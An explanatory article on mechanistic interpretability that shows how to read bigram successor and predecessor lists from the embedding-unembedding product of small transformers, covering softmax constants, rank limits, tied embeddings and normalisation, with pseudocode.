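# Reading bigrams from the embedding and unembedding matrices of small language models

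## How a small language model turns one token into a prediction of the next

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next in a passage. Most current language models are transformers, networks that use one large matrix to turn each piece of text into a list of numbers, pass those lists through a stack of layers, and use a second large matrix to turn the result into scores for the next piece. Multiplying the two matrices gives a table with one score for every ordered pair of text pieces. From this table, a researcher can list the pieces that score highest after "Barack" or before "Obama" based on the two matrices alone, without running the model on any text.

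This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour from its weights and internal values. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, gives the standard account of the table. Following one piece of text through a model helps show what the table contains and what it leaves out.

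### From a token to a vector

Language models work on tokens, which are words, word pieces or characters that the model treats as single units. The set of all tokens is the vocabulary, of size V. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. In a textbook example from *Transformers* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), "thanks for all the" becomes 5, 4000, 10532 and 2224. Tokens match words only roughly. Tokenizers usually attach a space to the word after it. Elhage and colleagues give the example of "Ralph", which is one token when a space comes first but splits into "R" and "alph" when there is none, such as after an opening quotation mark. Lists of tokens can therefore include such fragments.

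The token's number selects a vector from the embedding matrix, W_E. This matrix has d rows and V columns, and column a is the vector that stands for token a at the model's input. The width d can be 256 in a very small model and is 12,288 in GPT-3, the large model that OpenAI published in 2020. In code, this step is a table lookup, as in Made of Bugs' *Transformers for software engineers*. Mathematically, it is also a multiplication. If e_a is a "one-hot" vector, with a 1 in place a and zeros everywhere else, then W_E e_a is column a. Models aren't run this way in practice, but writing the lookup as a multiplication makes it possible to combine it with the model's other matrices.

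Column a is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each position in the text. Some models also add a vector for the token's position before the first layer. Attention and MLP layers then alternate, each adding its output to the running vector without overwriting it. An attention layer compares the vector at the current position with those at earlier positions and adds a weighted mixture of information from them. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer, also called a feedforward layer, adds a nonlinear function of the vector at the current position alone.

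### From a vector to probabilities

After the last layer most models normalise the vector, because very large or very small values make training unstable. Layer normalisation takes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of the vector's d numbers and computes

LayerNorm(x) = γ (x − μ) / σ + β

where γ and β are learned vectors that rescale and shift each coordinate. (RMSNorm, a common variant, leaves out the subtraction of the mean.) The formula looks like an obstacle to any simple multiplication of matrices, and most of it is not. As Elhage and colleagues explain, subtracting the mean is a fixed linear operation, so one can fold it into the neighbouring matrix together with γ; β contributes a constant. What remains is the division by σ, a single positive factor which differs from one vector to the next.

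The unembedding matrix, W_U, then turns the normalised vector into scores. It has V rows and d columns, one row for each possible next token. The score of token b is the dot product of row b with the vector: multiply the two lists of numbers place by place and add up. Made of Bugs describes each row as a query put to the vector, which brings out that the V scores do not interact at this stage. These raw scores are the logits. They can be any size and either sign, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results:

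P(b) = exp(logit of b) / Σ exp(logit of c), summed over all tokens c

A higher logit always means a higher probability, and adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged because the extra factor cancels. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) describes the same final steps, writing the prediction as the softmax of the product of the unembedding matrix and the normalised last vector of the residual stream.

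Suppose a model has three tokens, two dimensions, no layers and no normalisation. The embedding of "I" is (1, −1), and the rows of W_U are (−1, 1) for "I", (2, 0) for "am" and (0, 1) for "Sam". The logits after "I" are then −2 for "I", 2 for "am" and −1 for "Sam". Softmax turns them into probabilities of about 0.02, 0.94 and 0.05, so the model predicts "am".

### Bigrams

The invented model predicts the next token from the current token alone, which makes it a bigram model. A bigram is an ordered pair of adjacent tokens. Programs made such predictions by counting bigrams long before neural networks. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) call bigram predictions arguably the simplest nontrivial next-token predictions.

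*N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) builds a bigram model from a miniature text whose first two sentences are "I am Sam" and "Sam I am". With a marker at the start and end of each sentence, these two sentences contain eight bigrams. In the table below, the columns are the current token and the rows are the next token, which is the reverse of the textbook's layout.

| Next token ↓ / Current token → | start | I | am | Sam |
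|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| am | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Sam | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| end | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Dividing each count by the total of its column gives the probability of the next token. Here every column adds up to 2, so "am" follows "I" with probability 1, while "Sam" and the end of the sentence each follow "am" with probability one half. The probability of 1 is a result of the text being so small. Adding the textbook's third sentence, "I do not like green eggs and ham", lowers the probability of "am" after "I" to two thirds.

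A larger text gives a table of the same form, mostly filled with zeros. Jurafsky and Martin also count word pairs in the Berkeley Restaurant Project, a collection of 9,332 sentences that people addressed to a dialogue system about restaurants, with a vocabulary of 1,446 words. In lower-cased text, "i" occurs 2,533 times and "want" follows it 827 times, so the estimated probability of "want" after "i" is 0.33. Even among eight words that they chose because they go together, half of the 64 possible pairs never occur. The nonzero counts reflect several kinds of fact. A verb usually follows "to" because of grammar, while "food" follows 82 of the 158 occurrences of "chinese", which has more to do with what people in Berkeley wanted to eat.

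### The direct path and the table M

A transformer contains something of the same shape as these count tables. Because every layer adds to the residual stream, the final vector is a sum: the original embedding of token a plus whatever the layers contributed. Multiplying a sum by W_U is the same as multiplying each part and adding the results. Leaving normalisation aside, then,

logits = W_U W_E e_a + W_U (sum of all layer outputs)

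The first term is the contribution of the direct path, the route from embedding to unembedding that passes through no attention or MLP layer. It depends on the current token and on nothing else in the text. (Where a model adds position vectors at the start, these send a further contribution along the same route, one that depends on the position and is the same for every token.)

The matrix in that first term is the embedding-unembedding product, M = W_U W_E. W_U is V by d and W_E is d by V, where d is the width, so M is V by V. The entry M[b,a] is the dot product of row b of W_U with column a of W_E. It is the score for next token b when the current token is a, without any contribution from the layers. M is readable because each of its rows and columns corresponds to a token. The numbers inside an embedding are not readable in that way, since one could rotate all the vectors in the residual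 stream and adjust the matrices that act on them to match, without changing the model's behaviour. Such a rotation would leave M unchanged.

A model with no layers consists only of the direct path. Elhage and colleagues call this a zero-layer transformer. Its best possible M would approximate the logarithms of the bigram probabilities, because the model predicts the next token from the current token alone.

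Researchers read M in two ways. To find what follows a token a, they read column a, which holds the scores of all possible next tokens. The highest-scoring tokens form a's successor list. To find what comes before a token b, they read row b, which holds the score of b after each possible current token. The current tokens with the highest scores form b's predecessor list. This list ranks current tokens by how strongly they predict b, not by how often they come before it. In the restaurant sentences, for example, "i" is followed by another "i" five times, and "chinese" is followed by "i" only once. But "i" is much more common there than "chinese", so the probability that the next word is "i" is 0.002 after "i" and 0.0063 after "chinese". Ranking by conditional probability, which is closer to what a row of M offers, would therefore put "chinese" above "i", even though "i" comes before "i" more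 often.

How much either list reveals about a model depends on what the layers add. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* examines a transformer with one attention layer, one MLP layer, 4,096 tokens, a width of 256 and no normalisation, so the sum above holds exactly. When completing the capitalised word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model predicts "E" after the token "IN". The paper splits this prediction into three parts: the direct path scores "Mrs" highest, the attention layer "ely" and the MLP layer "ATION". The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that scores fairly high on all three. So even with one layer of each kind, the highest-scoring token in a column of M can differ from the token the model predicts.

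The more layers a model has, the more bigram information M can miss. GPT-3 has 96 attention layers and 96 MLP layers, all adding to the same vector, and many of them can respond to the current token and supply bigram information that M leaves out. Elhage and colleagues therefore expect M in larger models to hold the leftover bigrams that no general rule of grammar covers, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama". Researchers usually study small models because fewer layers add to the direct path's output and because M is smaller. With a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, M has about 16.8 million entries, which any laptop can compute and sort; with around 50,000 tokens, it has about 2.5 billion.

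Some models are tied, meaning they use the same matrix, transposed, for both embedding and unembedding. Untied models learn a separate matrix for each. *Representational Capacity* (2026) found that in several untied models, a token's input and output vectors are largely orthogonal, meaning their dot product is close to zero.

Evidence about how far to trust M comes from reading the lists in trained models and from removing single weights and measuring the effect on the model's predictions. It also comes from comparisons with counts from text, such as Chang and Bergen's, and from studies of training, such as *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021).

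## What theory says the product should contain

In a model with no layers, every prediction comes from M alone, so we can work out the scores that best predict a given text. These ideal scores are the standard for reading M in larger models, although the width of the matrices, tied embeddings and layers each make the actual scores differ from these.

### The best scores for a model with no layers

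Training lowers the cross-entropy loss. This is the average surprisal of the next token, and surprisal is minus the log of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next. Let P(a) be the share of positions in the training text where the current token is a, P(b|a) the share of those positions where b comes next, and Q(b|a) the model's probability for b after a. Then

L = −Σ_a P(a) Σ_b P(b|a) log Q(b|a)

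Each current token has its own column of M, so the best table minimises the inner sum for each a separately. By a standard result, Gibbs' inequality, that sum is lowest when Q(b|a) equals P(b|a) for every b. Softmax gives log Q(b|a) = M[b,a] − log Z(a), where Z(a) is the total of e raised to each score in column a. Combining the two, the loss is lowest when

M[b,a] = log P(b|a) + c(a)

Here c(a) can be any number and can differ between columns, because softmax cancels any amount added to every score in a column. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2017) proves that only tables of this form give the right probabilities, because two tables that produce the same predictions can differ only by a constant for each context, which in a bigram model is the current token.

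Only differences within a column therefore carry information about the text. In the restaurant sentences, "food" follows "chinese" 82 times and "lunch" follows it once. In the best table, the score of "food" in that column is log 82, or about 4.4, above the score of "lunch". The two scores could be 4.4 and 0, or 104.4 and 100. Adding one vector u to every row of W_U causes such a shift, because it adds the dot product of u with a's embedding to every score in column a. The predictions stay the same. The shift doesn't change a successor list, which comes from a single column, but it can change a predecessor list, which compares scores across columns.

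Word embeddings older than transformers have a similar structure. In 2014, Levy and Goldberg, in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, analysed the training method behind word2vec, a program that learns one vector for each word and another for each word that appears near it. The method raises the dot product for pairs that occur in the text and lowers it for k randomly drawn pairs per real one. Levy and Goldberg treated each dot product as a free variable, set the derivative of the objective to zero and found that the best value is

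log [P(w,c) / (P(w) P(c))] − log k

The first term is the pointwise mutual information of word w and neighbour c, which compares how often the two occur together with how often they would by chance. Word2vec thus factorises a large table of association scores into two thin matrices without constructing the table.

A second method in their paper, noise-contrastive estimation, comes closer to M. Its best dot product is log P(w|c) − log k, which is the optimum for M with the same constant in every column. Mutual information differs from this by the log of the word's overall frequency. A common token such as "the" therefore scores well in many columns of M, and ranks high in their successor lists, simply because it is common, whereas mutual information would discount it. Some models also learn a bias, a fixed amount for each token that is added to its logit in every context. Because the loss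 depends only on the sum of M and the bias, the bias can hold part of the overall frequency, which moves M towards mutual information.

### Rare tokens and unseen pairs

The optimum describes where training would end if it ran long enough. The gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each score, describes how it gets there. The part of the loss that depends on column a is

P(a) [log Z(a) − Σ_b P(b|a) M[b,a]]

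and the derivative of log Z(a) with respect to M[b,a] is Q(b|a). So

∂L/∂M[b,a] = P(a) (Q(b|a) − P(b|a))

Gradient descent moves each score against its gradient. If the model gives "food" a probability of 0.10 after "chinese", but the actual proportion in the text is 0.52, the score for that pair rises at a rate proportional to the difference, 0.42, times the frequency of "chinese".

The factor P(a) slows the learning of rare tokens. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the kth most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (Kunstner and Bach, 2025) studies this effect in a model that learns the whole V by V table directly, using squared error instead of cross-entropy to make the equations solvable. Every step multiplies the error in token a's entries by 1 − ηP(a), where η is the step size.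 If η is set to 1/P(a) for the most common token, that token's error vanishes in one step, but the token ranked 10,000th still has about 37% of its error after 10,000 steps.

They found that the number of steps needed to reach a small error grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size under gradient descent, but only with its square root under sign descent, which moves every entry by the same amount regardless of its gradient's size. Sign descent is their simplified stand-in for Adam, the optimiser used to train most language models, so the slowdown in a real model is probably much milder than the factor P(a) suggests. Both predictions were close to their measurements on bigrams from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens.

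However, no optimiser can make up for missing data. Kunstner and Bach estimate that with a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, the rarest token would appear twice in a row by chance once in a billion tokens. Their estimate omits the constant that makes Zipf frequencies add up to one, and including it gives roughly one in a hundred billion. Most pairs in the table therefore never appear in the training text.

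When a pair never occurs, P(b|a) is zero and the gradient is P(a)Q(b|a). This is always positive, so training lowers the score, but more and more weakly as the model's probability for the pair shrinks. Suppose the likeliest successor of a has a score of 0 and an unseen successor has −10. The unseen token's probability is then about 0.00005. Lowering its score to −20 would reduce the average surprisal after a by about 0.00005, too little to affect training much, so the text barely determines whether that score ends up at −10, −15 or −20. Together, though, such scores do matter, since 4,000 unseen tokens at −10 would take 15% of the probability. A low loss therefore requires most unseen successors to score well below the seen ones, but hardly depends on the order of the unseen ones.

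The ideal score for an unseen pair is log 0, or minus infinity, so no finite scores minimize the loss. In *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024) worked out what happens as a sufficiently wide model approaches this limit. The score differences among successors that occur in the text converge to the logs of the probability ratios, as in the formula above, while the gap between seen and unseen successors keeps growing. The table of scores then splits into a fixed part that holds the frequencies and a growing part that depends only on which pairs occur. Because the growing part dominates, two contexts with the same set of successors end up with vectors pointing in nearly the same direction, even if the frequencies differ.

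They checked this by training a four-layer transformer on simplified children's stories, with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and a width of 128, until its loss was within about 0.0001 of the lowest possible value. The angles between its vectors resembled the predicted ones. But the analysis assumes a width at least as large as the vocabulary, and few word-level models are that wide or train for so long relative to their data. The analysis is therefore better evidence of the direction in which training pushes M than of what M is in any particular model.

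### What a narrow matrix can hold

The derivations above assume each score can take any value. In practice, column a of M is a weighted sum of the d columns of W_U, with weights given by a's embedding, so the rank of M (the maximum number of linearly independent columns) is at most d. With V = 4,096 and d = 256, W_E and W_U together have about 2.1 million parameters, one for every eight entries of M.

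This means a model can't adjust one score alone. To raise the score of "York" after "New", training must change either the embedding of "New", which affects the scores of other tokens after "New", or the row of W_U for "York", which affects the score of "York" after other tokens. These side effects can be useful. If two cuisines share an embedding direction, seeing a token after one raises that token's score after the other. The side effects can also be accidental. In the one-layer model with 4,096 tokens, "utions" has the highest score after "IN", though it never follows "IN" in the training text. The limit on the product's rank may be tighter than d in wide models, where Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings concentrate in a relatively small fraction of the available dimensions.

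Yang and colleagues call the general form of this limit the softmax bottleneck. The true log probabilities form a table with one entry for each context and next token. Adding a constant to each context's entries changes the table's rank by at most one. So if d is smaller than that rank minus one, no choice of parameters gives the right probabilities in every context. They measured a rank of exactly 400 in the table of log probabilities produced by a recurrent network (an older kind of language model) with a width of 400 and a vocabulary of 10,000. They then built models that average the outputs of several softmaxes, which avoids the limit.

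| Softmaxes averaged | Measured rank | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6,467 | 58.62 |
| 5 | 8,930 | 57.36 |
| 10 | 9,973 | 56.33 |
| 15 | 9,981 | 55.97 |
| 20 | 9,981 | 56.17 |

Perplexity is e raised to the average surprisal, and lower is better. A perplexity of 2 corresponds to a choice between two equally likely tokens. Perplexity fell as rank rose, until the rank levelled off. In models that predict single characters, where a small vocabulary removes the rank limit, averaging several softmaxes brought no gain. Both results fit the theory, but the contexts here are whole preceding passages, which vastly outnumber single tokens. The results therefore don't show that the much smaller table of bigrams also needs a high rank.

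In *Bigram 3*, a January 2026 blog post, Ziming Liu tested the case in which the bigram table does have a low rank. He multiplied two random matrices to get a table of logits with rank R, applied softmax to get bigram probabilities, and sampled token pairs from them. The model had only an untied embedding and unembedding, so its predictions came entirely from M. With V = 10 and R = 3, it reached the lowest possible loss at a width of 3 but not at smaller widths. With V = 100 and R = 20, the gap to the lowest possible loss shrank roughly as one over the width, for widths up to 20. So the width has to match the rank of the table, which can be far below the vocabulary size. Liu chose the rank himself, so the experiment doesn't show what the rank is for real text.

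Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, studied narrow bigram models with random embeddings, training only the output matrix, with squared error. When they fitted these models to two collections of real text, WikiText-2 and OpenWebText2, the excess loss vanished only when the width approached the vocabulary size. For exact Zipf frequencies with V = 4,096 and d = 256, their equation implies that a little under half of the avoidable loss remains, given plenty of text. This figure is an upper bound under squared error, because training the embedding as well can only reduce the loss. We can infer little from it about the rank of real bigrams. A random embedding would fail even on a table of rank one, because the one direction needed to represent the table would almost never lie in the embedding's span.

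When the width is too small, the errors don't fall evenly across the table. Write δ[b,a] for the amount by which a score misses its ideal value. For small errors, the excess loss is approximately

½ Σ_a P(a) Var_a(δ)

where Var_a is the variance of the error over the successors of a, each weighted by P(b|a). An error on one pair therefore costs the model roughly in proportion to how often that pair occurs. Levy and Goldberg found the same kind of weighting in word2vec, whose objective penalises errors on frequent pairs more than errors on infrequent ones. They also measured the cost of narrowness on 1.5 billion tokens of Wikipedia. With one random pair per real one, word2vec's objective was 31.4% from its optimum at 100 dimensions and 7.4% at 1,000. One should expect M to be most accurate for common pairs, and a strange score for a rare pair may be the price of a good one elsewhere.

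A successor list can also have the correct top token even when the table as a whole is far from correct. Suppose every token has only one possible successor, the rows of W_U are spaced evenly around a circle in two dimensions, and each token's embedding points toward its successor's row. The correct successor then gets the highest score in every column, whatever the vocabulary size, and increasing the embeddings' norms brings its probability arbitrarily close to 1. But the second token in each list is a neighbor of the first on the circle, although it never follows the current token in the text.

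### Different matrices, same table

The two matrices that make up M are themselves far from unique. For any invertible d by d matrix S,

(W_U S⁻¹)(S W_E) = W_U W_E = M

In the invented three-token model, the embedding of "I" is (1, −1), and the rows of W_U are (−1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 1). Doubling the first coordinate of the embedding gives (2, −1), and halving the first coordinate of each row gives (−0.5, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The scores are −2, 2 and −1 before and after these changes.

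S can be any invertible matrix, so it can stretch or skew the space as well as rotate it, changing the lengths of embeddings and the angles between them. In a model with no layers or normalisation, individual coordinates and similarities between embeddings therefore have no fixed meaning, but each entry of M does, up to the constant in its column. Normalisation restricts S because it depends on the length of the vector, which stretching changes. Tying restricts S further, to rotations and reflections, because the unembedding must remain the transpose of the embedding.

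### Why tied embeddings make the table symmetric

Elhage and colleagues point out that there is no reason to expect W_U to invert W_E, despite the name "unembedding". If it did, every token would predict itself, and few English words follow themselves. Tied embeddings still push M somewhat toward self-prediction.

In a tied model, W_U is the transpose of W_E, so M = W_Eᵀ W_E. Transposing this product gives

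Mᵀ = (W_Eᵀ W_E)ᵀ = W_Eᵀ W_E = M

M is therefore symmetric, with M[b,a] = M[a,b]. Each entry is the dot product of two embeddings, which is the same in either order, so "York" after "New" has the same score as "New" after "York".

Equal scores don't quite mean equal probabilities, because softmax divides each column by its own total, Z. If "New York" and "York New" both have score s, the probability of "York" after "New" is e^s/Z(New), and the probability of "New" after "York" is e^s/Z(York). But a tied model with no layers would still produce both pairs equally often. In a long text sampled from it, each token a appears with a frequency proportional to Z(a), so the frequency of "New York" is proportional to Z(New) × e^s/Z(New), which is e^s. The same holds for "York New".

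The score of a token after itself is the squared length of its embedding, and the dot product of two vectors never exceeds the product of their lengths. The token with the longest embedding therefore scores at least as high after itself as any other token does. If all embeddings have the same length, every token is at the top of its own successor list.

Two more posts by Liu show what this does to a trained model. *Bigram 1* introduces the setup, in which the tokens are 10 points on a circle and each step of the text moves to the left or right neighbour with equal probability, so the best possible perplexity is 2. This walk produces every pair equally often in both orders, so the obstacle is not the table's symmetry but its self-scores, because a token never follows itself. *Bigram 2* reports that a tied model with nothing between the two matrices stayed far above a perplexity of 2 at any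 width.

Adding a linear map A between the matrices removes both constraints. The table of scores becomes

W_Eᵀ A W_E

and its transpose is W_Eᵀ Aᵀ W_E, so the table no longer has to be symmetric unless A is. In a transformer, an attention layer can supply such a map even when the only token it attends to is the current one, and this is how Liu's models contained it. With the map, the tied model reached a perplexity of only about 3 at a width of 2, but it could reach 2 at a width of 4, even with 1,000 points on the circle.

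In those solutions, A was nearly symmetric, as expected for a walk that runs equally in both directions. It also had negative eigenvalues. Along the directions these correspond to, two embeddings raise each other's score when they have opposite signs. Neighbouring points took opposite signs along these directions, and a token's score after itself fell because it always has the same sign as itself. Liu trained 12 models of width 4 from different random starting values. The six with two or three negative eigenvalues all reached a perplexity of 2.00, while the six with only one got stuck between 2.10 and 2.13.

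Predicting text that runs in one direction requires an asymmetric map. When Liu let the walk move only to the right, a width of 2 was enough for perfect prediction. One solution is to place the embeddings around a circle and use A to rotate each one by a step, so that it points at the next token. The raw product M = W_Eᵀ W_E would still be symmetric in that model and would put every token first in its own list. The raw M of a tied model can therefore be a poor guide to bigrams that the model has learned completely.

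### What the layers leave for the table

Untied models avoid the symmetry, but as soon as a model has layers, M need not match the bigram statistics. Setting normalisation aside, let G(b,x) be the amount that all the layers together add to the logit of b in a context x that ends in token a. The logit is then M[b,a] + G(b,x). Consider the simplest case, in which the layers respond only to the current token. The loss is lowest when

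M[b,a] + G(b,a) = log P(b|a) + c(a)

The training text determines the sum of the contributions from the product M and the layers, but not how much each contributes. If "Obama" should score 6 above "Smith" after "Barack" and the layers already contribute 2 of that, M has to contribute 4. If the layers contribute 7, M has to contribute −1, which means it scores "Smith" above "Obama".

This is why Elhage and colleagues describe M as a kind of residual, containing the bigrams that the rest of the model doesn't account for. They also compare a one-layer model's weights to the weights in a regression with correlated variables, where one weight may be zero because another component already performs the same role. A low score in M is therefore weak evidence that a model did not learn a bigram.

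The gradient makes the idea of a remainder more exact. In a model with layers, the gradient on M[b,a] is

P(a) (average of Q(b|x) over contexts ending in a − P(b|a))

It reaches zero when the model's average probability for b after a matches the frequency in the text. If each score in M could vary independently, training would set it to correct the average error that the layers leave for that pair. M's limited rank prevents an exact correction, and the correction keeps changing during training because the layers are learning too.

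The layers can also cancel part of what M contributes. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, and some MLP neurons delete information from the residual stream by writing the negative of what they read. Some of these heads attend mostly to the current token. If one of them subtracts part of a token's embedding, it cancels part of that token's column of M before the softmax, so even a large score in that column may have little effect on the model's prediction.

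## How to list successors and predecessors

A successor list comes from one column of M and a predecessor list from one row, so either takes a few lines of code and no text. The predecessor list is less reliable because it compares scores from different columns, which training does not put on a common scale.

Both lists require the word to be a single token in the form it has in running text, usually with a space in front. "York" has separate rows and columns with and without the space, and a name that the tokenizer splits has no row or column of its own. The map from the final vector to the scores must also be linear. It is linear in GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019. But Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) note in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* that BERT, an older model that fills in missing words, passes the vector through a small nonlinear network before the output matrix.

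### The successor list

To list the tokens that a current token a favours as its successors:

1. Look up the embedding of a, which is column a of W_E.
2. Apply the model's final normalisation to it, including the learned gain γ and bias β.
3. Multiply the result by W_U to get one score for each possible next token.
4. Sort the scores and keep the k highest.

```
successors(a, k):
    x = final_norm(W_E[:, a])
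    scores = W_U @ x + b_U
    return top_k(scores, k)
```

@ stands for matrix multiplication, W_E[:, a] is column a of W_E, and b_U is the output bias, which is zero in models without one. In a model without normalisation, step 2 is skipped and the scores are column a of M plus b_U.

This procedure is a special case of the logit lens, which nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020) introduced. The logit lens treats the running vector after an intermediate layer as the final vector and multiplies it by W_U to see which tokens score highest. Before the first layer, the running vector is the embedding, plus a position vector in models that add one, so the result is a successor list. nostalgebraist applied the method to GPT-2, a tied model. At the input, the method returned roughly the input token itself, as expected with tied matrices. After one layer, the results already resembled the model's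 final prediction more than the input.

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo, two families of openly available models. Even where the lens seemed to work, its outputs were hard to interpret because a model can represent the same feature differently in different layers. This objection applies to a successor list only if one reads the list as the model's early guess. Apart from the effects of normalisation, the list accurately describes what the direct path adds to the logits. But an embedding with a nonsensical successor list may still hold plenty of information about what follows token a, in a form that the first layer can use but W_U cannot.

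### The predecessor list

To list the current tokens that most favour a next token b:

1. Take row b of W_U.
2. Apply the final normalisation to every embedding separately.
3. Multiply the row by all the normalised embeddings to get one score for each possible current token.
4. Sort the scores and keep the k highest.

```
raw_predecessors(b, k):
    X = final_norm(W_E)          # one column at a time
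    scores = W_U[b, :] @ X
    return top_k(scores, k)
```

The output bias can stay out of this calculation, since it adds the same amount to every score in the row.

The result is fragile partly because each column has its own arbitrary constant c(a). A row contains one score from each column, so its scores include V different constants.

The other reason is that embeddings differ in length. A dot product equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, and only the length of b's unembedding is fixed along a row of M. Suppose that length is 1. An embedding of length 10 at a cosine of 0.3 scores 3, while an embedding of length 4 at a cosine of 0.6 scores only 2.4, although its direction is much closer to b's. Normalisation gives all embeddings the same length before the gain acts on them, which would reverse this order.

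Dar and colleagues leave layer normalisation out of their analysis on the grounds that it changes a vector's magnitude but not its direction. This justifies ignoring the division by σ in a successor list, where it rescales all of the embedding's scores equally. The same reasoning doesn't apply to a predecessor list, which compares the magnitudes of different embeddings, or to the learned gain, which changes a vector's direction.

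### Repairing the column constants

The repair is to apply a log-softmax down each column before reading the row:

log P(b|a) = M[b,a] − log Z(a)

As before, Z(a) is the sum of e raised to each score in column a. If a column contains an extra constant c, both M[b,a] and log Z(a) rise by c, and the difference stays the same. With normalisation and the output bias included, the procedure becomes:

```
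predecessors(b, k):
    X = final_norm(W_E)
    for each token a:
        scores = W_U @ X[:, a] + b_U
        logZ[a] = logsumexp(scores)
        row[a] = scores[b] - logZ[a]
    return top_k(row, k)
```

The function logsumexp computes log Z(a) without overflowing. e^89 is too large for a single-precision number, so the function subtracts the largest score in the column before exponentiating and adds it back after taking the logarithm.

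Applying the softmax along row b does not give the probabilities of b's predecessors, even though the results are positive and add up to one over all current tokens. The softmax subtracts the same amount from every score in the row, so the order stays the same as in the raw list and all the arbitrary constants remain.

### Three different rankings of predecessors

Even a correctly repaired list may not contain what its reader wants, because "the tokens that come before b" can mean several things. Sorting by the raw score M[b,a] finds the tokens that give b the highest logit. Sorting by P(b|a) finds the tokens after which b is most likely. Someone who wants the tokens that most often precede b needs P(a|b), the share of b's occurrences that have a immediately before them. Bayes' rule connects the two probabilities:

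P(a|b) = P(b|a) P(a) / P(b)

For a fixed b, P(b) is the same for every a, so the order depends on P(b|a) multiplied by the frequency of a.

Suppose "New" occurs 1,000 times in a text and "York" follows it 500 times, while "of" occurs 20,000 times and "York" follows it 600 times. Suppose also that a model with no layers has learned the exact log probabilities, and someone then adds 5 to every score in the column for "of".

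| | "New" | "of" | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Times it precedes "York" | 500 | 600 | "of" |
| Probability of "York" after it | 0.5 | 0.03 | "New" |
| Log of that probability | −0.69 | −3.51 | "New" |
| Raw score after adding 5 to "of" | −0.69 | 1.49 | "of" |
| Same score after log-softmax | −0.69 | −3.51 | "New" |

Adding 5 to the column for "of" moves "of" from below "New" to above it in the raw list, without changing any of the model's predictions. Any constant greater than 2.81 would do the same. The raw list now agrees with the ranking by counts, but only by accident. Adding 5 to the column for "New" instead would have put "New" first by a wide margin, again without changing the text or the predictions.

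Pointwise mutual information may look like a fourth ranking. For predecessors it gives the same order as P(b|a), because

log [P(a,b) / (P(a) P(b))] = log P(b|a) − log P(b)

and the last term is constant for a fixed b. "New" is 2.81 ahead of "of" on either measure, however common "York" is. Converting to mutual information therefore has no effect on the order of a predecessor list, though it can change a successor list.

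Ranking the predecessors of b by P(b|a) favours rare tokens. A misspelling that occurs only twice, both times before "York", would have a probability of 1 and rank above "New", though it accounts for only two occurrences of "York". Training also adjusts the columns of such tokens least. Leaving out tokens below a minimum count removes many of them, and multiplying by P(a) moves them down the list.

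The frequencies P(a) are not in M, so they normally have to come from counting text. A model with no layers offers another way, since its table determines how often each token would appear in a long text that it generated. Start with any set of frequencies p, replace each p(b) with the sum of P(b|a) p(a) over all a, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. In a model with layers this is no longer reliable, because the table doesn't hold the model's full bigram predictions. (Sorting scores by their measured effect on predictions also requires text, and gives yet another order.)

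### Folding in the gain and the bias

Many scripts multiply W_U by W_E directly, without the final normalisation. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model*, a teaching notebook on GPT-2, for example, passes the embeddings straight to the output matrix and takes the ten highest scores. nostalgebraist applied the normalisation but left out the learned gain and bias. These two methods and the full calculation can give different successor lists for the same model.

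Written out in full, the score for next token b after current token a is

(1/σ_a) Σ_i W_U[b,i] γ_i (W_E[i,a] − μ_a) + Σ_i W_U[b,i] β_i

where i runs over the d coordinates, and μ_a and σ_a are the mean and standard deviation of a's embedding. Folding the gain into W_U means multiplying column i by γ_i once and using the resulting matrix from then on. *further comments*, a set of notes for the interpretability library TransformerLens, derives it line by line and argues that treating the gain and the next matrix as separate objects never makes sense.

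The gain can change the order of a list. For example, if the normalised embedding is (1, 1) and two successors have unembedding rows (2, 0) and (0, 1.5), their scores without the gain are 2 and 1.5. With a gain γ of (0.5, 1), the scores become 1 and 1.5, so the second successor now ranks first.

The gain does little to stop tied models from predicting the current token. If we ignore the mean and the bias, the product becomes the symmetric matrix W_Eᵀ Γ W_E, where Γ is a diagonal matrix of the gains. If all the gains are positive, each entry is a weighted dot product of two embeddings, and a token's score for following itself is still a sum of squares with positive weights.

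The bias term at the end of the formula shifts each successor's logit by the same amount for every a, so it can be added to b_U. The model's predictions include this bias, so it belongs in any calculation of probabilities, and therefore in log Z. It is better to leave it out of a list meant to show what the embedding of a contributes by itself, because it raises the same tokens in every successor list.

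### Centring

Researchers subtract three different averages from these matrices, and the subtractions have different effects.

Layer normalisation centres a vector by subtracting the average of its d numbers. Centring each column of W_E in advance, along with everything else that writes to the residual stream, leaves the model's output unchanged. It would change the output of a model with RMSNorm, so according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, both centring and the folding of biases should be switched off for RMSNorm.

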